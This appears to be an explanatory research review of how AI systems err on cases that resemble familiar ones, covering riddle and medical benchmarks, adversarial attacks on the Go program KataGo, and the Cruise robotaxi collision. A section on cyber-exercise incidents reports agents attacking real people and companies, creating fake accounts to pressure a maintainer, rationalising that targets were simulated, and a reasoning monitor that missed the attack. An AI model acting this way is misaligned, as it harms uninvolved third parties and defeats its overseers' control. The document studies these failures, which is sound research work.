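RoR-Bench, Phantom Recall and *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* all tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The riddle study tested older and newer models on the same items, which allows a comparison between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47 points lower on the altered riddles than on the real ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 10 points lower. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 both had a gap of 43 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, 63 points, and also the highest score on the real riddles.

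Models had therefore improved by early 2026, but some improved much more than others, and generally more capable models did not always do better. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so none of these figures should be quoted as the failure rate of a current system. Rerunning the published riddles would only partly show how current systems perform, because newer models may have seen the altered versions in training. Testing them on a few dozen newly altered riddles, which would take an afternoon to write, would give a more trustworthy answer.

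## Results in medical diagnosis

Textbooks and exam questions repeatedly describe typical patients, so a language model has many chances to learn a diagnosis as a prototype. Altered medical cases are harder to check than altered riddles, because only people with medical training can tell whether the new answer is right. Three tests from 2025 and 2026 were designed to detect when models rely on familiar patterns, but only MedEinst pairs each look-alike with a control case.

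### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, writing out their reasoning first.

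| Model | Original questions right | Altered questions right | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The first two are reasoning models. (The paper's text gives three of the drops to the wrong models, but its table agrees with The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.)

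Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. For the same reason, these aren't look-alike cases. The patient has no feature that makes the familiar answer wrong, and a model can't repeat that answer because it is no longer on the list.

The new option may also be harder to choose. A model can pick the original answer by ranking it above the others, but it has to reject every other option to pick "None of the other answers". If it correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, independently, it rejects all three in 73% of questions. Exam questions also usually ask for the best option, so a model may choose the best one left. Making the same substitution in newly written questions would help separate the explanations, since a model can't have memorised their answers. If scores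 fell just as far, memory would be an unlikely cause of the original drop.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026), a follow-up from the same Stanford group, removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told models to choose the best answer or abstain if none was appropriate. DeepSeek-R1 still chose an option 78% of the time, although in the earlier study it had correctly picked "None of the other answers" on 57 of 68 questions. The questions and prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that models pick "None of the other answers" much more readily than they abstain.

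Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.4 chose an option on 64% of these questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 81%. A prompt that encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain lowered these figures to 42% and 65%. It lowered accuracy on intact questions by only about one point for four of the five models. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most but lost more accuracy.

Answer options also help models find the right answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models medical questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with them and 50.9% without. Some of that difference may come from questions with several reasonable free-text answers. Even so, multiple choice alone isn't enough to test how a model would respond to a doctor's notes.

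### Questions written to trigger a reflex

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual medical response is wrong. In one, a patient who takes a blood thinner is less alert than normal. Doctors would usually order a head scan to check for bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain, so the right answer is to gather more information. In another, the blood-pressure reading comes from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring again and invented a special cuff for the forehead.

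Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. A panel of three physicians had screened the questions to make sure a new medical graduate could reasonably answer them. This makes it less likely that the models scored lower because they lacked medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that a particular model had the knowledge it needed.

The test also lacks control cases. Just over half of the questions include seeking more information as an option, which would benefit a model that tends to ask for more. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the situations are unlikely to occur in practice. Many would therefore fail the requirement that practitioners can explain how a case might arise.

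Kim and colleagues measured confidence by running each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counting how often the answers agreed. Even the best models' answers agreed more often than their accuracy justified, and smaller models were worse. This is some evidence that the errors were stable, but it doesn't show whether the written answers contained warnings.

Kim and colleagues call a model "confidently incorrect" on a question if it was right in no more than 4 of the 15 runs, even if it gave a different wrong answer every time. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently incorrect" on eight. The researchers treat such clear-cut results as evidence that the questions weren't flawed, because ambiguity should produce mixed answers. But a wrong answer key could also make a model look consistently wrong.

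Newer models have since done better. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions on later models, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. It and three other reasoning models did not differ significantly from the five physicians. The newer models were also generally better calibrated. However, the questions are public, so some models' training data may have included them.

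Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people, because Claude was reliably right on 11 of the 20 questions that most physicians missed. The comparison favours the models because the researchers picked questions that the physicians had failed.

### How MedEinst makes its pairs

MedEinst's cases come from DDXPlus, which *MTDiag* (2026) describes as a synthetic dataset of 1.3 million patients with 49 diseases. Chen and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

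1. They selected patients for whom the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable.
2. A language model rewrote each record as a description in the patient's own words.
3. A language model replaced a detail that favoured the original diagnosis with one that favoured its rival.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the new diagnosis fitted the altered case, and Chen and colleagues kept the pair if at least two of them agreed.

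This produced 5,383 pairs. In one control case, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain and is short of breath. He and a family member have both had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The look-alike keeps the family history but replaces his earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein, and the intended diagnosis is a clot in the lung.

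Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs, answering yes or no to questions such as whether the diagnoses were appropriate and the edit was minimal. They approved 96.1%. If the other 3,883 pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty, too few to change the main results.

But the physicians saw the intended diagnoses and didn't take the test, so nobody knows how many look-alikes they would have got right. In the chest-pain case, for example, an earlier clot makes a clot in the lung more likely, but the patient is still a young smoker with a family history of collapsed lungs. A careful doctor would probably order a scan before settling on either diagnosis.

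### What the models answered

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly and got both cases right in 15.8% of pairs. In the roughly 2,920 pairs where it got the control right, it gave the look-alike the right diagnosis about 850 times (29%), the control's diagnosis about 1,515 times (51.9%, its trap rate) and another wrong diagnosis about 560 times (19%).

The table gives the same breakdown for other models, calculated from the published rates.

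| Model | Controls right | Then right on the look-alike | Then the old diagnosis | Then another error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 28% | 43% | 29% |

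These results are poor, but random guessing between two diagnoses could also produce a trap rate near 50%. A solver that narrowed every case down to the two leading diagnoses and tossed a coin would get half the controls right and have a trap rate of 50%, but it would choose the old and new diagnoses about equally often. GPT-5 gave the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as the new one, so it was biased towards the old one.

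The pull probably did not come from a prototype. The control patients fit two diseases about equally well, so they were hardly the typical presentations Chen and colleagues describe, and GPT-5 missed 46% of them. MedEinst seems to measure how well a model responds to one changed detail in an ambiguous case. That is worth knowing, but it may be a poor guide to how a model does when a patient's symptoms look exactly like a textbook heart attack.

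The study did not measure confidence, so it has no silent trap rate. It used GPT-5 to classify the errors, and human experts checked some of the labels. The reasoning left out the changed detail in more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, included it without enough analysis in another 43%, and explained it away in 22%.

### Are stronger models trapped more?

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models learn the usual patterns so well that they overlook evidence against them, an effect they call "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". The published figures give the claim some support. Across the ten general-purpose models they tested, trap rates tended to be higher for models that got more controls right (correlation about 0.76, or 0.60 without Gemini 2.5 Pro).

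The paper finds no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness. In the Qwen3 family, though, the trap rate fell from 54.2% for the model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 43.5% at 32 billion and 43.3% at 235 billion. The two larger models also got fewer controls right than the smallest one, so these results don't contradict the link between accuracy and the trap rate.

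That link has a simpler explanation. More of a weak model's correct control answers are lucky, and a lucky answer is less likely to come up again on the look-alike. The model's errors are spread across different answers, which lowers its trap rate without making it better at noticing the changed detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's trap rate was nine points lower than GPT-5's, yet when they had answered the control correctly, both models got 29% of the look-alikes right. Most of the Qwen3 family's improvement also came from replacing trap answers with other wrong answers. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro combined high control accuracy with clearly worse results on the look-alikes, and one model isn't enough to establish a general rule.

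A later test with newer models suggests the opposite. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had a three-person medical team write 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and children's health. Their trap rate counts any wrong answer to the altered case in a pair after a right answer to the original. The rate was 50.4% for GLM-5, which did worst on the originals, and about 26% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best. By the same measure, GPT-5's rate on MedEinst would be 71%.

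Many of these errors may have nothing to do with the original case. GPT-5.4 missed 25.6% of the altered cases, not much more than the 22.6% of originals it missed. GPT-4o, aided by a search system, got 64% of the altered cases right whether it had solved the original (107 of 167) or not (32 of 50). If the first diagnosis strongly influenced its answers, it might do worse on altered cases after solving the originals. That influence could still exist but be hidden, because a model that solves the original is probably better at that area of medicine and so should do better on the altered case too.

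The claim that stronger models are trapped more often has not been proven, and given the newer results it seems unlikely to hold in general. Anyone comparing systems should publish all three outcomes for cases where the system answered the control correctly, as in the table above.

### What structured checking gained

Chen and colleagues also built a checking method, ECR-Agent, around Qwen3-32B. The model lists five possible diagnoses and, separately, the patient's findings. It then searches the medical literature for findings that distinguish the diagnoses. Each diagnosis gains points for findings that match it and loses points for findings that conflict with it or are expected but missing. The full version also learns from 853 training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes.

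| System | Controls right | Both cases right | Trap rate | Look-alikes right after a right control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 29% |
| With the checks | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 36% |
| With the checks and training cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 35% |
| With a debate between several copies | 29.7% | 10.3% | 40.3% | 35% |

The share of pairs with both answers right doubled, but most of that gain came from diagnosing more controls correctly. Among pairs whose control was diagnosed correctly, the full method got the look-alike right only about five percentage points more often than the model alone. The debate method did as well on this measure, though on a smaller set of controls that may have been easier.

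The training and test cases came from the same synthetic dataset and covered the same 49 diseases, so the full method may help less on other data. The checks can also be wrong. In the chest-pain example, the system wrongly recorded the earlier clot as ruling out a collapsed lung, although a person can have both.

Adewuyi and colleagues tried a similar method, which picks out the important details in a case and searches medical references for how each one changes the treatment. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's trap rate from 25.8% to 20.3%, a difference of about ten pairs. Ordinary search was less useful because the two cases in a pair were so alike that it tended to return the same passages for both.

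### Knowing a fact and not using it

None of these tests includes a knowledge check, but Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) used something close to one in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They gave six models short clinical descriptions and asked whether a statement followed from the description, contradicted it or was left open. In one example, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a common dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and the statement says the treatment should control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. The intended answer is contradiction, because the dose is dangerous for her.

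The models averaged 25% on tasks of this general kind, which is below chance, and 4% on those that, like this one, combined a patient, a drug and a dose. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether statements such as "this dosage is contraindicated" were true, the models were right 92% of the time. Their wrong answers were also very consistent from run to run.

Here a familiar association (metformin helps people with diabetes) seems to have overridden something the models knew. But the evidence is weaker than the figures make it look. The direct question mentions the danger, so it is an easy test of what the models knew. The intended answer is also debatable, because an unsafe dose of metformin can still lower blood sugar. And there were only ten examples of each kind of task.

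### Does novelty alone hurt?

Look-alike cases wouldn't need a decisive feature if models failed simply because a question was new. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested something close to this possibility in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*. They gave five models 50 questions from a published exam-preparation book and 50 that they had written and kept private, in both English and Turkish.

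The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 4.1 points worse on the new questions to 1.3 points better, within the five-point margin the researchers set in advance. But the models made no errors on 88 of the 100 questions, so the test was too easy to reveal much. A five-point margin is also generous when the overall error rate is only 2.3%.

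Nananukul and Kejriwal found a somewhat larger effect on harder questions. They showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question, which is easier for a model that has seen it. Models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, though such questions may also be easier in other ways. Both studies suggest that models score slightly lower on unfamiliar questions when the usual knowledge still gives the right answer. The larger drops on altered questions therefore need another explanation, such as a misleading resemblance, an awkward format or a badly made question.

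The genetics study found few errors, but on each of the five questions that produced more than one, every wrong answer was the same. One of these questions asked for the smallest human chromosome. Scientists numbered the chromosomes roughly by size, which suggests 22, but chromosome 21 is smaller. Half of the ten answers were "22". This question is the closest to a look-alike in the study, and it came from the published half. The matching wrong answers suggest that asking a second model may not catch this kind of error, although five questions are too few to be sure.

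### Evidence from real patients

Real health records include cases that resemble one illness but are recorded as another. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) analysed the errors of a diagnostic system on patient descriptions drawn from such records. Of those errors, 13% involved older patients with unusual symptoms. One patient had fallen, was confused and had trouble speaking. The system suggested a stroke, but the recorded diagnosis was pneumonia. Infections often cause these symptoms in old age. However, a stroke was a reasonable first suspicion and would have been dangerous to miss, and some of the recorded diagnoses were unreliable.

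Handler and colleagues cite evidence that advanced models can outperform doctors on some diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases, but such averages can hide failures on rare patients. In their own results on realistic health questions that lacked important information, models answered too soon in 5% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, when the question sounded urgent, and in 73% to 96% when it sounded harmless. Models seem less likely to answer too soon when a question contains signs of danger, but a serious condition that resembles a harmless one may give no such signs.

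Most of these tests also give the model all the facts, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models had to gather the information themselves. Newer models did better, but scores levelled off at 68%. A model that settles on a familiar diagnosis too early may never request the finding that would rule it out, and tests can't detect this error if the written case already includes that finding.

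A hospital could build a more direct test from its own records. For each missed diagnosis, it could find a patient who arrived with the same complaint and actually had the ordinary disease, then give the model both cases with only what the doctors knew at the time. Real patients always differ in more than one detail, so the hospital would need far more pairs than a test with edited cases would.

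## Results from systems that act: Go programs, driverless cars and software agents

A system that acts may never report how it has interpreted a situation, so a tester has to infer this from its behaviour. The system can take the same harmful action because it misinterpreted the situation, because it interpreted the situation correctly but pursued the wrong goal, or because it never learned what to do.

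### A Go program that misjudges rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and much of the game depends on judging this correctly. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human.

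Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of its opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The second program is otherwise so weak that human amateurs beat it.

KataGo chooses its moves by examining possible continuations. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of 1,000 games to this opponent. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Looking further ahead didn't help more, probably because the neural network that misjudges the ring also evaluates the positions reached in the search. Klein's commanders had a similar problem when they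 imagined an action, because they relied on the same experience that had produced their first impression.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured its ring of stones, when it was too late to save them. Anyone relying on the estimate would have had no warning until then. In some games, though, it swung wildly before it settled, which might have alerted a careful observer.

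Wang and colleagues also compared a ring position with a copy in which one changed stone broke the ring. Activity in KataGo's network was fairly similar for both positions until the 26th layer, where a few components differed sharply. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same components, so the misjudgement seems to involve the ring itself.

### What retraining achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions to start 0.08% of the program's practice games. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against it, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after the opponent was trained further, it was winning again with a slightly different ring.

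Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, KataGo and its opponent took turns retraining against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. This tested an idea from KataGo's developer that KataGo's type of network evaluates groups by a local rule that fails on large rings.

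| Program | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each program faced an opponent trained specifically against it, so the rows are not an exact comparison of the defences. Retraining made KataGo harder to beat, but it still couldn't defend against rings in general. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned them one at a time, rather like the chess specialists who had learned a single exception and then misapplied it.

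It is unclear whether this is false recognition. KataGo evaluates ordinary groups correctly and gives the ring the same evaluation, with no sign of uncertainty. But Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes at all. If so, KataGo may lack a skill that amateurs learn easily. Neither study includes a knowledge check that would settle the question.

The win rates also don't show how often KataGo makes this error in ordinary games, because the opponents were trained to provoke it. Other searches for confident errors also provoke them deliberately. People had practised with KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Such searches take a lot of computation, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method, MADRID, which looks for situations that a game-playing system handles badly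 and doesn't need to train an opponent.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and an engineering firm, Exponent, examined the technical causes. Exponent's findings, as Carrier Management (2024) and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarise them, give this sequence:

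1. The software correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the other car. It slowed slightly just before the taxi hit her.
2. After the impact it lost track of her, because most of her body was out of view of the laser sensor that detects objects.
3. It classified the frontal impact as a side collision.
4. Its response to a side collision was to pull over, so the taxi moved forward.

In this report's terms, the side collision was the prototype and the woman under the car was the decisive feature. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side collision, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The taxi was also capable of the right response, an emergency stop where it was, so a missing skill is a less likely explanation for its error than for KataGo's.

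The software also failed to track the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them, according to Electrek (2024). Had it tracked her, the taxi might have stayed put even after mistaking the crash for a side collision. A human driver wouldn't need to classify the collision correctly to know to stop and check. The investigation found that an attentive driver would have noticed some sort of impact and not driven on without looking into it, IoT World Today reports.

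Remote staff might have caught the error, but the investigators couldn't establish exactly what the staff saw that evening, according to Fortune (2024). The investigation also wasn't fully independent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report covers GM's role in little detail. This is less reason to doubt the technical findings, because they are unflattering to Cruise.

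In November 2023, Cruise recalled its 950 driverless cars and updated the software so that they would stay in place after a collision like this one. A safer default response limits the harm from wrong labels even if they remain as common as before. But a car may now block traffic after a harmless bump, a drawback that would show up in the control cases.

Engineers could test how much each fault contributed by replaying the recorded sensor data and correcting one fault at a time. If the simulated car stays put when given the right collision label, the wrong label was enough to cause the dragging. They could then restore the wrong label and correct only the tracking of the woman's legs.

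### A software agent that attacked a stranger's project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

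This looks like a false match with security exercises, in which the people and companies are usually fictional. In its reasoning, the model called the maintainer a "persona". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were still unsure in August how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident without an internet connection. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's history into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and replaced wording that implied the maintainer was fictional. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating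 that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real.

With about four additions, the model usually said when asked separately that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. If it had only mistaken a real person for a fictional one, correcting the mistake should have stopped at least some of the attacks. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

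The result doesn't establish that the model believed throughout that the person it attacked was real. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after each step of the runs with 16 additions, the model answered "simulated" more often the longer it had worked. It may have started with the right answer and argued itself out of it. It hadn't simply lost track of the information in the summary, because the instruction not to attack, in the same place, stopped most of the attacks.

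Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted character, although many human programmers use such assistants.

One-sided errors are weak evidence of a motive, because an ordinary false match also produces them, as it did among the crew of the USS Vincennes. The 16 additions did not change the model's actions, which is much stronger evidence against simple misrecognition.

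### Three more agents and what stopped them

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies the same kind of test to separate incidents, in which models had been told they had no internet access but a faulty setup connected them to the real internet. Anthropic was investigating its own models, but its conclusions are fairly critical of them.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the company, changing one thing at a time.

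| Change | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model had already recognised this. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its mistake seems to have been believing it had permission. A tester who had tried only the registration record might have wrongly concluded that the model understood the situation and attacked anyway.

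The second model, an unreleased research model, mistook other organisations' systems for part of its exercise. In the original incident, it stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs, and in none when a fictional name replaced the real one. Adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real made it stop every time. These results are close to what would be expected if the model had misrecognised the situation, although the pressure to finish also mattered. When the instructions allowed the model to give up without penalty, it always did so within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

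In the third incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only 1% during the incident. This is a partial check of the model's knowledge, since it could recognise a real system when shown the evidence in isolation.

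Hints that the system was real made the model much more likely to mention that it might be real, but didn't clearly change what it did. When told bluntly that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative.

That seems to contradict AISI's result, but timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic placed its statement in the output immediately before the model's next action, while AISI put its additions in a summary from which the model continued working. In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came last, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

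### Separating misrecognition from other causes

The basic test is to change only what the system is told or can see about the situation and check whether its action changes. A second version of the test should remove the misleading resemblance, as a knowledge check does.

| Cause of the bad action | Decisive feature made unmistakable | Misleading resemblance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | The system acts correctly | The system acts correctly |
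| Wrong goal | The bad action continues | The bad action continues if it still serves the goal |
| Missing skill | The action may change, but not reliably to the right one | The system still acts wrongly |

Real results will often be mixed, as they were for Mythos 5. These precautions make them easier to interpret:

- **Separate facts from orders.** "The maintainer is a real person" corrects a belief, while "do not attack" gives a new instruction. A system with the wrong goal may still obey the instruction, so stopping after it is weak evidence of misrecognition.
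- **Try more than one fact.** The system may have misjudged permission, ownership or danger instead of whether the target is real.
- **Vary the strength and timing.** A hint may fail where a plain statement works, and a plain statement may wear off after a few steps.
- **Include a neutral edit.** Adding a neutral statement to the research model's reasoning raised the share of runs in which it stopped from 5.5% to 14%. Some of the effect of any edit may come from the interruption itself.
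- **Judge by actions.** When Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if its target were certainly real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

A system may also refrain from an action for reasons unrelated to recognising the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, and Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. In the other runs, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A tester who counted those runs as correct recognition would overestimate the model's ability to recognise the limits of the exercise.

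Anthropic's newer models made such attempts in 1% of runs or fewer, but were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra made an attempt in 32% of runs, and in 89% it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. These figures therefore may not show what either company's models would do outside a test.

The written reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking for errors. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

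## Whether people and AI systems fail for the same reason

Most of the methods for testing look-alike cases come from experiments on people. How much else a tester can borrow from those experiments depends on an argument by analogy:

1. Human expertise rests largely on recognising familiar situations.
2. Recognition can go wrong without causing any doubt.
3. AI skill rests on something similar.
4. AI systems will therefore also make silent errors on look-alike cases.

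Tests with altered riddles have already shown that language models give familiar answers where they don't fit. The comparison with people is useful for predicting when these errors will happen and what might prevent them, so it matters whether both fail for the same reason.

### How far experts rely on recognition

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), a paper about AI agents, argues that a chess grandmaster in a new position reasons from deeply learned principles instead of copying the move from the most similar position in memory. It therefore rejects the idea that expertise is a matter of matching. Klein's model also includes a deliberate step, in which the expert imagines an action before taking it.

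The argument holds as long as recognition supplies the first idea. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them find a good move without calculating every possibility. The chess specialists who rejected a working plan because of one bishop seem to have applied a remembered exception, and reasoning from principles might have prevented the mistake. Principles surely matter too, but recognition often determines what an expert reasons about.

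Another objection is that real experts know their limits. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist giving judgments outside their field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. This is a good reply to the claim that experts are overconfident about everything, but it is less convincing for look-alike cases, which seem to fall within the expert's field. A structural engineer who recognizes that a question is about chemistry may still not notice that a familiar-looking beam is an exception.

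How often experts fail silently is much less certain, because the experiments on physicians and chess players didn't measure it properly. The second premise is therefore safe only as a claim that experts can fail this way.

### What happens inside a language model

The obvious objection to the third premise is that models do more than look up stored answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represented "Texas" internally, then used that to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

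The full paper, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, includes a medical case. The model was given notes on a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The notes didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but the model represented it internally, along with rival diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. When the researchers suppressed the representation of pre-eclampsia, the model instead chose loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnoses.

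This counts against simple lookup, but it looks rather like recognition as Klein describes it, in which cues evoke a familiar type of case and that type determines what to check next. The researchers also describe the case as a textbook one. The case shows that the model can represent an alternative, but not that the model would choose it when a single detail required it.

Behaviour provides better evidence of a similarity between people and AI systems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known puzzles to make them easy, then moved the altered versions into an unfamiliar setting. Every model did better in the new setting. The familiar wording evidently caused some of the errors, much as the smothered mate kept chess players from seeing a shorter win.

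However, familiarity doesn't always make errors more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results from questions about pairs of scientists, whose fame was measured from their Wikipedia pages. Models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, with one Claude setting's error rate falling from 34% to 17%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models were simply drawn to famous names. Perhaps models know enough about famous people to rule them out, which would fit the chess and medical results, in which detailed knowledge protected people from false matches.

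### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Anthropic also investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts instead of declining to answer. The researchers looked for internal signals, which are patterns of activity that track a concept. They found a group of "can't answer" signals that are on by default when a user asks a question. If the question is about a person familiar to the model, "known entity" signals suppress the "can't answer" signals and the model answers.

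The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers turned on the "known entity" signals for Batkin, the model named a sport anyway, such as chess. When they suppressed the corresponding signals for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, but it declined when asked about a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known entity" signals were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined here too, so it had apparently answered because it recognised the name rather than because it knew the answer.

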